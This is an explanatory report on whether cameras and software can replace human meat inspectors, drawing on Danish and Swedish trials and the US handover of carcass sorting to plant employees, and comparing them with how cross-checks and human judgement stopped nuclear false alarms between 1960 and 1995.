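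The developers of Denmark's VetInspector want it to recognise every fault on the official Danish list, including diseased livers and other organs. Veterinarians and supervised students classified pictures of about 3,000 carcasses to train it, and veterinarians classified about 4,000 sets of organs. *Preliminary investigation into the development or acquisition of advanced digital post-mortem inspection* (Duffy, Pinheiro and colleagues, 2024) reports that the veterinarians disagreed about which faults were present, how severe they were and which birds should fail. Because the software is trained on these classifications, more computing power cannot settle which of them were right.

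In *VetInspector an automated tool for post-mortem inspection of broiler chicken*, Majewski, Fagertun and colleagues (2025) list the lack of a gold standard and the rarity of diseased birds as problems in validating their system. They call it "an excellent inspection tool in the hands of the official veterinarian".

A study of foot sores and leg burns, *Validation of an automated system for at-slaughter assessment of footpad dermatitis* (van Staaveren, van Langeveld and colleagues, 2026), shows how much people can differ. Three experienced assessors graded photographs from slaughterhouses in France and Poland. All three gave the same grade 80% of the time on a set of 100 feet, mostly clear examples, but 34% of the time on a set of 1,000 feet with more borderline cases.

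No gold standard was available, so the researchers used the middle of the three human grades as a "silver standard". The camera agreed with it better than the assessors agreed with one another, with kappas of 0.60 to 0.70 against 0.33 to 0.47. But a middle grade reduces the effect of individual quirks, so a fourth human assessor might also have agreed with it better than with any one colleague, and the result does not prove that the camera outperformed a person. When the assessors outlined the sores, their measurements closely matched the camera's, which suggests that much of the disagreement was about where one grade ends and the next begins.

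Coverage may matter more than accuracy here. Danish staff score 100 feet from each batch by hand, while a camera can score nearly all of them. But according to Alban and colleagues, a person can judge how deep an ulcer goes, which counting more feet does not reveal.

### A veterinarian on a video link

Cameras can also let a person judge carcasses remotely. At a Swedish slaughterhouse, two official veterinarians tried this with 400 pig carcasses that other inspection staff had taken off the line. One examined each carcass in person, and the other inspected it by live video while a technician held the camera and handled the carcass on request.

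Three to six months later, each veterinarian watched recordings of the same 200 carcasses he or she had examined in person, so that differences between veterinarians would not affect the comparison of the two methods.

Agreement was high. One veterinarian scored above 0.8 on an adjusted kappa for 21 of the 22 possible findings, and the other for 19. A score of 0.8 means the same answer for 90% of the carcasses. On the most important decision, whether to condemn the whole carcass, one veterinarian scored 0.82 but the other scored only 0.44, which means a different answer for about 28% of the carcasses. The second veterinarian watched shorter recordings, made during the colleague's inspections, and may have needed a view that the colleague never asked for.

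The study's agreement between in-person and video inspections is less impressive than it sounds, partly because many faults were so rare that agreement mostly meant finding nothing both times. Agreement also doesn't establish accuracy, since a veterinarian who misses the same abscess in person and on video is still counted as agreeing.

Video inspection was also slower, with recordings averaging about five to six and a half minutes, while inspection in person took less than two. That could suit a small abattoir in the far north, where an inspector might otherwise drive for hours to see a few animals, but it would be too slow for a line with a carcass every eight seconds. The Swedish results therefore support having a veterinarian examine suspect carcasses remotely, but they provide little evidence on whether someone in an office could watch a fast line, or whether software could replace the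 veterinarian.

### What neither can see

Faeces on meat matter because they carry bacteria. Tholen and Upmann (2024), in *Contribution of the main contaminating materials during pig slaughter*, compared dirty and clean patches of pork rind. Even small amounts of gut or stomach contents raised the total bacterial count up to 1,000-fold and the count of Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes E. coli and Salmonella, up to 100,000-fold. Grease from the overhead rail and foam from the airways made no significant difference. A camera may therefore do little for hygiene if it mostly finds grease rather than faeces.

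But the clean patches still carried roughly 3,000 bacteria per square centimetre, and their appearance didn't show which kinds. Neither an inspector nor an ordinary camera can see Salmonella or Campylobacter, which Duffy and colleagues name as two of the most important hazards in poultry. A camera may examine carcasses more consistently than a tired inspector, but it can still detect bacteria only if they have left a visible mark.

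Other kinds of light can help cameras detect a little more. Tushar and Mostafa describe a system that makes traces of faeces glow, which researchers tested on 404 chicken carcasses. It found contamination that people had missed by eye, and some of those spots tested positive for Salmonella. Because the glow comes from the faeces, it shows where bacteria are more likely to be but cannot show whether Salmonella is present. A bird whose skin picked up Salmonella from dirty water might not glow.

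None of the comparisons between cameras and inspectors measured illness. In the 2% example, the camera finds 19 more dirty carcasses in 10,000. That would prevent illness only if workers then removed the contamination properly and those carcasses would otherwise have made someone ill. Most of the bacteria that reach customers may be on carcasses that looked clean.

A camera might do more good by alerting plant staff to a fault further up the line. It examines every carcass in the same way, so a sudden rise in soiled ones could show within minutes that a machine has started tearing intestines, and staff could repair it before hundreds more carcasses went past. Tushar and Mostafa think this kind of monitoring may be the most useful application, but they say researchers still need to show that acting on the alerts reduces defects.

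## What happened when parts of food inspection were handed over?

No country appears to have fully automated official meat inspection, so the only evidence comes from partial handovers. In the largest one, slaughter companies' employees took over carcass sorting from US government inspectors. Contamination did not clearly get worse afterwards. But the government tested the change in plants that volunteered, and it never collected the data needed to tell whether the handover itself made meat safer or more dangerous.

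### How far cameras have got

European law allows machines a larger role in inspecting poultry than in inspecting pigs and cattle, where a camera may only assist the official inspection. According to *Opportunities for Regulatory Authorities to Assess Animal-Based Measures at the Slaughterhouse* (2023), officials need to examine only a representative sample of each poultry flock if the plant has a system for finding and separating faulty birds that satisfies the official veterinarian. That wording seems to cover cameras as well as employees, and the law sets no minimum accuracy for either.

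A camera could therefore lawfully check many chickens that no official ever examines, but progress has been slow. Duffy and colleagues report that the European Commission approved VetInspector, the Danish camera system for chickens, in September 2021. Four years later, researchers were still validating cameras for chicken inspection. Alban and colleagues describe sampling about 100 flocks between May and October 2025, with pilot projects to follow validation and publication. A machine also needs a fixed threshold for condemning a carcass, whereas veterinarians have so far used their own judgment. A survey asked 155 official veterinarians how severe each fault would have to be before they condemned a carcass.

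Slaughterhouses already use other cameras for tasks related to the official decision, but none of them passes meat on its own. One grades foot sores on chickens, and another marks faeces on beef carcasses for a worker to remove.

The American handover shows what can happen when someone with a commercial interest in the result takes over an inspection from the government, but it is a poor guide to how machines would fail. Tired sorters miss different birds at different plants, while a flaw in widely used software could let the same kind of bad bird through at every plant that uses it. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning one fault that defeats several supposedly separate safeguards.

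### Company employees take over the sorting

An agreement with the inspectors' union limited the American pilot to 20 chicken plants, five turkey plants and five pig plants. On an ordinary chicken line, up to four government inspectors each examined as many as 35 birds a minute and told plant workers what to remove. In the pilot, plant workers found and removed the bad carcasses first. After the *Glickman* ruling, a government inspector had to examine every carcass left after the workers' sorting. Other inspectors could move around the plant, checking records, sanitation and samples of carcasses.

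FSIS argued that its inspectors had been spending much of their time on faults such as bruises, which do not make people ill. In 2014 it made the arrangement permanent for poultry but let plants keep their older systems (FSIS, 2014). It capped the new lines at 140 birds a minute. The 20 chicken plants from the pilot could continue at up to 175, according to FSIS's *Maximum Line Speed Rates for Young Chicken and Turkey Establishments* (2026). A similar system for pigs followed in 2019.

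An inspector who examines 35 birds a minute has 1.7 seconds for each, while one who sees every bird on a line running at 140 a minute has 0.43 seconds. FSIS replies that the job is now easier because employees have already sorted, washed and trimmed the birds. That is reasonable if the employees sort well, but the pilot had no required or standard training for them.

The companies' incentives are another worry. A plant loses money on every carcass it throws away, but it rarely pays for an illness that nobody traces back to it. Thomas Gremillion of the Consumer Federation of America points out that health authorities register only one in 29 Salmonella illnesses. In *Moving USDA's Food Safety and Inspection Service*, Gremillion (2026) also quotes agency researchers as saying that plant managers invest in safety only while it is profitable.

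### Fifteen years of pilot, little proof

In 2011 FSIS compared the 20 chicken plants in the pilot with 64 similar plants outside it and concluded that the new approach would be at least as safe as the old one. GAO, Congress's audit office, was not convinced. In *Food Safety* (2013), it acknowledged that Salmonella was significantly less common in the pilot plants from 2006 to 2008, but noted that the difference was no longer significant in the last two years of the data.

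The comparison was weak in any case. FSIS had taken the samples for its routine testing programme, so the set of plants changed from year to year. Officials could not tell GAO how many plants each year's figures covered. Between 2006 and 2010, the number of samples fell from 3,935 to 1,390 in the pilot group and from 1,026 to 427 in the other group.

FSIS also had more than a decade of records on how often the pilot plants broke its contamination and quality standards, but it analysed only two short periods. Most of the records were on paper at individual plants, and compiling them would have taken too much work.

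There was even less evidence for other animals. FSIS never finished evaluating the turkey pilot because its five plants were too few, yet it extended the new system to turkeys, partly by generalising from chickens. The pig pilot covered five of the country's 608 pig plants. In May 2013 USDA's inspector general found that FSIS had not critically assessed whether the pig pilot had measurably improved safety at each plant.

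FSIS defended the pilot in Food Safety News' *Full Disclosure*, saying that GAO had made just two recommendations and that FSIS was already acting on both. In Government Executive's *USDA* (2013), its administrator, Alfred Almanza, said that faeces appeared about half as often in the pilot plants, that Salmonella was 20% less common, and that the new system would prevent at least 5,000 illnesses a year.

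GAO's main criticism still applies to these figures. A company that volunteers for less government sorting may well already run a cleaner plant, which would have less Salmonella under either system. FSIS could have addressed this by randomly choosing which applicants converted first and taking the same number of samples from each applicant.

American plants slaughtered about 8.4 billion young chickens in 2012, which gave the agency plenty of carcasses to study, but it still could not show what effect its own pilot had. A trial in nuclear warning would need a much more careful design because real tests there are so rare.

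### After the switch

The permanent poultry system produced better data. FSIS's *Modernization of Poultry Slaughter Inspection* (2019) compares 72 plants over three months before and three months after they converted, leaving out the month on either side of the change. The main measure was a check in which a roaming inspector took ten birds off the line and looked for faeces and signs of blood poisoning. Inspectors did this twice in an eight-hour shift under the old systems and were supposed to do it every hour under the new one.

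Checks rose from 36,948 to 141,429 and violations from 381 to 1,238, but the share of checks that found a violation fell slightly, from 1.02% to 0.87%. Inspectors found more violations because they checked almost four times as often, not because the birds were dirtier. The old checks covered birds about to enter the chiller, while the new ones cover birds that the last inspector has not yet seen, so the improvement is somewhat larger than the percentages suggest.

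Even hourly checks cover very few birds. A line running at 140 birds a minute processes 67,200 in a shift, and the roaming inspector examines 80 of them. If each failed check meant one bad bird in ten, about 60 birds a shift would reach the last inspector with a visible fault, and the checks would catch one of them about every 14 shifts. The checks can show whether a plant's sorting is getting worse, but the last inspector still has to catch individual bad birds, with 0.43 seconds to look at each bird on the line.

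The results on sanitation are harder to interpret. Inspectors observed the plants' cleaning procedures during production 19% more often, and the share of these checks that found a violation rose from 12.5% to 15.5%. FSIS attributes this to inspectors having more time. More time for each check might explain the higher violation rate, but so could dirtier plants.

The government handed over quality control more fully than any other part of inspection, and the results are not encouraging. FSIS almost stopped checking finished birds for quality faults such as leftover feathers. Its inspectors did 44,030 of these checks in the three months before the switch. Afterwards they did 492 checks of a new kind, mostly reviews of the plant's own records, and about one in eight found a violation.

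For public health, Salmonella matters more than feathers. Alvares (2017), in *Update on Preliminary Analysis of Modernization of Poultry Slaughter*, reported that FSIS had found no significant change in pathogen levels at 55 plants that converted. He also compared large plants under the new and old systems over 12 months:

| Large plants | Chicken carcasses with Salmonella |
|---|---|
| Older systems | 4.1% |
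| New system, all plants | 4.5% |
| New system, former pilot plants | 2.9% |
| New system, other plants | 8.9% |
| New system, other plants without the worst one | 4.0% |

One plant accounts for most of the 8.9% positive rate among recently converted plants. It produced 22 of the group's 36 positive samples, and the figures imply that around four in ten of its samples were positive. Without it, the recently converted plants did about as well as plants under the older systems. The former pilot plants did significantly better, but they had volunteered in the 1990s.

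Food & Water Watch's *Privatized Inspection System Produces More Contaminated Chicken* (2018) is less favourable. The campaign group found that 30% of plants in the new system failed the government's Salmonella standard, a higher rate than among other plants. This need not contradict Alvares, who compared the share of carcasses with Salmonella, because two groups of plants can have the same average share while one has more plants over the limit.

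The 2014 rule also required every poultry plant, whichever inspection system it used, to write procedures for preventing contamination and to test its own birds. Across 176 plants, the share of chicken carcasses with Salmonella fell from 3.0% in the year to June 2014 to 1.6% in the year to June 2016. There was no comparison group, so something else may have caused the fall. But the fall was much larger than the overall difference between the old and new inspection systems, which suggests that who sorted the carcasses mattered less than what plants did to keep them clean.

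### Faster lines

In February 2026 FSIS proposed to let every chicken plant in the new system run at up to 175 birds a minute, which would leave the last inspector 0.34 seconds for each bird. The agency relied partly on a commissioned study by L. A. Cox (2021), who found no significant increase in Salmonella at plants with permission to exceed 140 birds a minute. These plants had to meet certain criteria to speed up, so they may have been better run than the rest.

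Testing for Salmonella also can't show whether an inspector can keep up, because nobody can see it at any speed. A better experiment would put birds with known faults on the line and count how many the inspector caught at 140 and at 175 birds per minute. FSIS instead cites its pilot, in which it says inspectors examined birds effectively at the higher speed. Consumer and other groups opposed the change in the Safe Food Coalition's *Comments on Proposed Rule* (2026).

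FSIS proposed removing the line speed limit of 1,106 pigs an hour. It had let six plants, which slaughter about 19% of the country's market pigs, run at limits of between 1,206 and 1,450 an hour. The top speed allows 2.5 seconds for each pig. *Maximum Line Speed Under the New Swine Slaughter Inspection System* (FSIS, 2026) reports that these plants kept contamination under control. The inspector in charge could still order a slower line, but only after noticing a problem.

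### Fewer inspectors, but not because of AI

FSIS has also been losing staff. Laura Zaks of the National Sustainable Agriculture Coalition, an advocacy group, counts 786 fewer employees in four main inspection jobs between January 2025 and June 2026, a fall of 11%. Zaks (2026), in *FSIS Staffing Losses Put Small Meat Processing at Risk*, breaks the losses down as follows:

| Job | Employees lost | Share of that job |
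|---|---|---|
| Food inspectors, including those on slaughter lines | 463 | 56% |
| Public health veterinarians | 177 | 27% |
| Consumer safety inspectors, who check plants' controls | 106 | 2% |
| Compliance investigators | 40 | 28% |

Gremillion attributes part of the agency's shrinkage to its long-running effort to move inspection tasks to plant employees, and part to the government-wide cuts of 2025. Neither he nor Zaks estimates how much each contributed. No machine took over the work, so these losses are not evidence about automation.

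The handover was supposed to free government staff for more useful checks, so it matters who is left. Most of the consumer safety inspectors, who do the roaming checks, are still there. But the agency has lost more than a quarter of the veterinarians who decide what happens to suspect carcasses.

USDA reports that FSIS's permanent staff fell from 8,403 to 7,997 in the year to September 2025. Zaks says the departing inspectors are not being replaced, but in its budget plan USDA expected field staff to grow from 7,259 to 7,588 in 2026 and headquarters staff to shrink.

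FSIS does use AI, but to help identify food safety risks. Food Safety Magazine's *Live From IAFP with USDA Leaders* (2026) describes an August interview with FSIS administrator Justin Ransom about using large language models, the technology behind chatbots, for this purpose. He also discussed how video glasses and AI-assisted imaging could change inspections, and why human judgment should remain part of the work. Inspectors are not known to wear such glasses on the line.

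In April 2025, CBS News' *FDA making plans to end its routine food safety inspections, sources say* reported that the FDA was drawing up plans to leave most routine food inspections to state and local authorities. The FDA already paid 43 states and Puerto Rico to do some of these inspections. The officials who described the plan said it was not final and might need money from Congress. An FDA spokesperson denied that the agency was suspending routine inspections, but this denial did not rule out giving them to the states later.

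### Violations that nobody fixed

The deadly Listeria outbreak of 2024 came from a Boar's Head plant in Virginia. Beach (2026) writes in *USDA to expand testing at deli counters* that inspectors had repeatedly found violations there, but the problems went unresolved. Better detection would not have been enough at this plant, because inspectors were already noticing and recording hazards, which is what people usually want a camera to do.

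As part of its response, USDA will have inspectors take four swabs from surfaces in the plant whenever they sample ready-to-eat meat, starting in January 2027. Swabs can detect Listeria that inspectors can't see, and FSIS says it will use the results to make sure plants address the source of the contamination. Inspectors at Boar's Head had already recorded many violations, so the swabs will help only if someone makes the plant act on the results.

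Salmonella in raw poultry raises a similar problem. According to Gremillion, the industry won a lawsuit in 2001 that stopped FSIS from enforcing its Salmonella standards, so a plant can fail them and keep selling chicken. The Biden administration proposed enforceable limits for the most dangerous contamination, but the Trump administration shelved the proposal. Until FSIS can enforce its standards, a more accurate test would mostly improve the government's count of failing plants.

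## How have nuclear warning systems failed, and what stopped the false alarms?

American and Russian warning systems have falsely reported nuclear attacks several times. Sensors misidentified the moon, sunlight and a research rocket as missiles, and in 1979 and 1980 American computers displayed missiles that no sensor had detected. Each time, people rejected the warning before anyone launched a weapon. They usually had a second source of information to check, and most of the alarms came when nobody was expecting a war.

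### Seven conferences a day

Other things on the ground and in the air give off heat much like a missile's. A satellite that ignored all of them might also ignore a missile, so the United States kept its sensors sensitive and had duty officers sort out the results in conference calls. Two senators, Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, gave the numbers in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980):

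| Type of conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment, with senior commanders | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack, with the President | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows add up to 3,850 calls in 18 months, or about seven a day. Fewer than 4% concerned a possible threat, and only about one threat assessment conference took place for every 1,000 calls.

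The routine calls came when sensors detected something real or after staff had moved or adjusted the sensors. NORAD, the warning command, estimated that a computer or communications link also sent false information two or three times a year. Nobody kept records of these faults before June 1980.

### The moon, the sun and stray rockets

In October 1960, a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, and the system reported a missile attack. An echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds to return, and by then a radar has sent many more pulses. A computer that matches the echo to a recent pulse will place the moon a few thousand kilometres away, where a missile might be. Officers quickly understood that the report was false, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). In the usual account, they doubted it partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita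 Khrushchev, was in New York. No bombers appear to have taken off in response.

A radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, raised a false alarm at 4 a.m. Washington time on 3 October 1979. It reported with "high confidence" that a submarine had fired a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off the coast. William Odom, military assistant to President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was on the conference call. Odom wrote that day in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that the Pentagon duty officer should technically have brought in Brzezinski and the Defense Secretary. The officer held off because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Odom found it "very chilling" to hear NORAD repeat that it had high confidence while he wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

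Two days later, Odom reported in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (1979) that the cause was still unknown and that the software should have been able to tell a falling space object from a missile. Hart and Goldwater later attributed the alarm to a rocket body about to fall out of orbit. If they were right, the radar had tracked a real object and the software had misclassified it.

In March 1980, the Soviet Union launched several real missiles from submarines during a training exercise near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan. One missile's possible landing area included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, changed its readiness, and the aircraft from which a president could command a nuclear war began to taxi. Commanders held a threat assessment conference and ended it after five minutes, once they had established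 that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980), Odom called the decision to hold the conference prudent.

The best-known Soviet false alarm came on 26 September 1983, when a satellite warning system reported one American missile launch and then four more. UPI (2019) attributes the signals to sunlight glaring off high clouds. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, on duty at a satellite warning centre near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that an American first strike was unlikely to consist of five missiles, that the system was new, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He had to report before the radars could have settled the matter, and he was proved right only in the minutes that followed. Soviet forces are not known to have moved.

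Petrov, the officer who doubted the warning, did not control any missiles, and his superiors would still have had to believe the warning and persuade the leadership to act on it. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) therefore goes too far in crediting him with stopping a Soviet retaliatory launch. But if he had reported the attack as real, his superiors would have received the report at a bad time. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and a declassified American review concluded that the United States may have put relations "on a hair trigger".

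On 25 January 1995, Russian radars detected a rocket rising off the Norwegian coast. It carried instruments to study the northern lights, but it was large and its early flight resembled that of a missile from an American submarine. The warning activated President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear command system, according to Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019). Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice never reached the radar crews. After several minutes, the crews' tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia, and the alarm ended without a Russian launch.

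### Attacks that existed only in the computer

On 9 November 1979, test data entered NORAD's live warning system, and its screens showed a massive Soviet attack. In his explanation to Carter, attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown mentioned more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. A later National Security Archive headline puts the total at 1,400 missiles. The display was convincing because it was designed to look like a Soviet attack. David Wright, in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (2015), says there was "no mistaking the signatures" of an all-out attack. Brown acknowledged that NORAD's staff could not immediately identify the alarm as false.

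Satellites and some of the radars also sent their data to SAC and the Pentagon without passing through NORAD's computers. Within about a minute, officers there saw that these sensors were working normally and detecting nothing. Brown said that commanders conclusively judged the warning false in less than six minutes. By then the alarm had set off a response. NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the President's emergency aircraft took off without him.

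Accounts conflict on whether the other forces raised their alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) reports that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had increased their alert. According to another of the archive's headlines, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway", which is hard to reconcile with Brown's figure of six minutes. Brown had access to the military's records, but he was also trying to reassure the President.

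Newspapers blamed someone who had loaded the wrong tape. NORAD could not reproduce the failure, and the following March its commander, General James Hartinger, was still not sure whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but the request was refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, the government paid $16 million for a separate test facility, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). Hartinger thought the new facility would let work on the computers continue without affecting the live system.

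The next failure, in May 1980, involved the messages NORAD used to check its lines to the other command posts. NORAD sent these messages constantly, in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The device that assembled them began replacing zeros with 2s at random, so that 000 might become 002 or 200. Investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent chip.

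On 28 May, a display at SAC showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and one at the Pentagon's alternate command post in Maryland briefly showed 9,000. Nobody moved any forces. The alarm of 3 June lasted much longer, as Brown described to Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980):

| Minutes after the first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
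| Under 2 | SAC orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 missiles, and the duty officer calls a conference |
| Soon after | The Pentagon's display shows 220 land-based missiles, all of which have already landed |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

Officers soon concluded that the data were false because the numbers differed between command posts and changed without any pattern, and the sensors had detected no launches. NORAD's own screen stayed clear because its data came by another route. That helped NORAD rule out an attack, but it also kept NORAD from seeing what it was sending to everyone else.

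The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater say he did this to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference also triggered preparations for an attack, and a command aircraft in the Pacific took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat. It stayed in the air for several hours. The President's emergency aircraft taxied into position, and an officer held it there, according to a White House fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) forwarded to Brown.

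In one account from these months, Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning Carter to recommend retaliation when Odom called again to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. Robert Gates, who had worked for Brzezinski, dates this to November 1979, while Wright, in *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* (2016), dates it to 3 June 1980. June fits better because the June alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington, whereas PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* puts the start of the November alarm shortly before 9 a.m. The numbers Brzezinski remembered are also close to the 200 and 2,020 on SAC's display.

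NORAD then added software to catch any repeat of the error. On 6 June it tried to reproduce the fault by running the system in the same configuration as before, and succeeded. The new software did not catch the error at once. SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed 6 and the one in Maryland showed 2,020. Bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD quickly reported that it had no confidence in the displays, but SAC did not end its alert until 17 minutes after the first false display. GAO lists a threat assessment conference that day, but it is probably mistaken, because the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that afternoon, says officials kept the alarm below that level.

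The chip may not be the whole explanation. Changing zeros to 2s cannot produce 6 or 9,000. In July, Brown also told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspect circuit fail again.

NORAD switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software. It also changed the test message so it no longer looked like an attack warning, and installed a screen showing what it was sending out. SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds, under most conditions, before alerting the bomber crews.

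### The alarm that a person sent

Hawaii's false alarm of 13 January 2018 began with a surprise drill, not a faulty sensor or computer. A supervisor at the state's emergency agency played a recorded warning of a missile attack that contained both the word "exercise" and a statement that it was not a drill. An employee who later said he had believed the warning was real chose the live alert from a menu and confirmed his choice, which sent a missile warning to phones across the state.

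The US military confirmed within minutes that there was no missile, but the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones, partly because it had not prepared one. Nuclear forces did not respond because the alert went to the public, not to the military's warning system. Hawaii had a human in the loop, but one person could send the alert alone, so the agency later required two people.

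### Judgement, cross-checks and calm

The alarms ended for a mixture of reasons:

| Alarm | Individual judgement | Check against other evidence | Political situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1979 | An officer held back a required call | No second radar saw a missile | No crisis |
| November 1979 | Officers noticed inconsistencies | Satellites and radars detected nothing | Poor relations, no crisis |
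| March 1980 | Officers sorted out the odd track | The missiles landed in Kamchatka | Tension over Afghanistan |
| June 1980 | Officers distrusted the changing numbers | Satellites and radars detected nothing | Tension over Afghanistan |
| September 1983 | Petrov reported a false alarm | Radars detected nothing, but only later | Severe tension |
| January 1995 | Little is known | Radar tracked the rocket away from Russia | Good relations |

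Cross-checks were the main safeguard in the American cases. Even the officer who held back a required call in October 1979 did so largely because a second radar had not confirmed the first. His judgement allowed time for the check, whereas a machine programmed to follow the rule would have placed the call.

Petrov relied more on his own judgement than the others did. His argument about the five missiles was sensible, but it depended on how many missiles the faulty system reported. If it had reported 500, as NORAD's test data might have, the same reasoning would have suggested a real attack. Another officer might have passed the warning on, so Petrov's decision shows that a person can overrule a machine but not how often people do.

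The calm of early 1995 probably made it easier for Yeltsin to wait. An alarm is also more likely to be false in calm times, because an attack is less likely then.

### How much is a second sensor worth?

Suppose that the chance of a nuclear attack in any year is 1 in 1,000, that the warning system detects 99% of attacks, and that it produces one serious false alarm a year. In an average year there will then be 0.00099 true alarms and one false one. The chance that a given alarm is real is:

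0.00099 ÷ (0.00099 + 1) = about 0.1%

A commander who believed the system because it was "99% accurate" would be wrong 999 times out of 1,000.

Now suppose that two different types of sensor must agree, such as infrared satellites and radar, and that they falsely agree only once in 10,000 years. If the pair still detects 99% of attacks, the calculation becomes:

0.00099 ÷ (0.00099 + 0.0001) = about 91%

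The figure of once in 10,000 years follows from simple assumptions, though it sounds very optimistic. If two sensors each give one false alarm a year, and the alarms last half an hour and come at random, the two sensors' alarms will overlap about once in 8,800 years.

They will overlap far more often if a single fault can affect both sensors. Even a rare common-cause failure of this kind removes most of the benefit:

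| What has to happen before an alarm sounds | Serious false alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| One type of sensor reports an attack | 1 a year | 0.1% |
| Two independent types agree | 1 in 10,000 years | 91% |
| Two types agree, but share a fault once in 100 years | About 1 in 100 years | 9% |
| Two types agree, but share a fault once in 10 years | About 1 in 10 years | 1% |

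In 1979 and 1980 the satellites and radars were independent, but NORAD's computer combined their data and sent the result to everyone else. A fault in that computer could make it look as if several sensors had detected an attack. The two-sensor rule still worked because SAC and the Pentagon also had direct feeds from some of the sensors. The radars that watched for land-based missiles reported only to NORAD, so when SAC's display showed 2,020 of those missiles, SAC could check it against the satellites but not against those radars. If every feed had passed through the same computer, as it might in a more modern and better integrated system, the officers would have had no independent data to check the warning against.

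Requiring two sensors to agree protects against a faulty sensor, but much less against misinterpreting a real launch. Wright notes that the Soviet Union was testing 50 to 60 missiles a year in the early 1980s. Satellites and radar could both correctly detect one of these, and somebody would still have to work out where it was going. Another radar would have confirmed the Norwegian rocket too.

The probability that an alarm is real depends heavily on the assumed chance of attack, which nobody knows. If that chance were 1 in 10,000 a year, an alarm from both sensors would be real only about half the time. If the chance rose to 1 in 100 during one week of crisis, and false alarms were no more common than usual, an alarm from a single sensor would be real about 34% of the time instead of 0.1%. The alarm would still probably be false and would look the same on the officers' screen, but it would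 be much harder to dismiss.

Requiring two sensors to agree before declaring an attack reduces false alarms but increases misses. If each sensor independently detects 99% of attacks, both will detect only about 98%. The requirement also delays the warning, because radar picks up a land-based missile several minutes after satellites do. Slaughterhouses have reason to act when either the camera or the inspector flags a carcass, because a miss there is worse than a false alarm.

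SAC effectively used both approaches. A single warning was enough to start the bombers' engines, which crews could switch off again, but a retaliatory launch would have required much more.

### Near misses, or a system that worked?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had come nowhere near nuclear war in June 1980. The electronics had produced false information, but "the human part correctly evaluated it". They considered SAC's alert prudent because bombers that stayed on the ground could be destroyed within minutes, and starting their engines was still many steps short of ordering an attack. Brown took a similar view of the November alarm, telling Carter that "the systems worked as designed".

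Officials were less comfortable in private than in public. After the June alarms, Brown told Carter that his confidence in the computers had weakened further and that the situation was "very serious", though he still trusted the human safeguards. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, Odom urged Brzezinski to set up an outside commission, because the military "cannot be left to review the problems alone". He also wanted forces that could survive an attack, so that the President could choose when to respond rather than having to do so within five or ten minutes of a warning.

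Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev also complained, writing to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom dismissed the complaint as the start of a propaganda campaign. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought the complaint had merit and was disturbed by what he called "complacency" about false alerts.

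The political scientist Scott Sagan argues, according to the National Security Archive's summary, that NORAD was slow to learn. Officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape instead of asking why such a small fault could spread so far through the system. NORAD's repairs support his argument. It moved testing away from the live system after November, but a different part failed seven months later. It then wrote software to catch that fault, but the software did not catch it promptly.

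Sagan also asks what would have happened if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. At 50 to 60 tests a year, the chance of one starting during the 33-minute alarm on 3 June was only about 1 in 300. A crisis is the more serious possibility because it could last for weeks and make every officer more willing to believe a warning. Bruce Blair, a nuclear analyst, argued that plans to launch before enemy missiles landed had weakened the older safeguard of waiting for confirmation of an attack.

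Hart and Goldwater have the better case that a launch was not close in 1979 or 1980, because the highest-level conference never met and only the President could have ordered a launch. But Brzezinski's phone call, which they do not mention, shows that a false warning could come within a minute of reaching the President without that conference. Hart and Goldwater also worried that officers might not have recognised a real attack if stray data had come first. The June alarms were easy to recognise as false because the numbers made no sense, but the November data looked like a real attack, so the direct sensor feeds mattered much more then.

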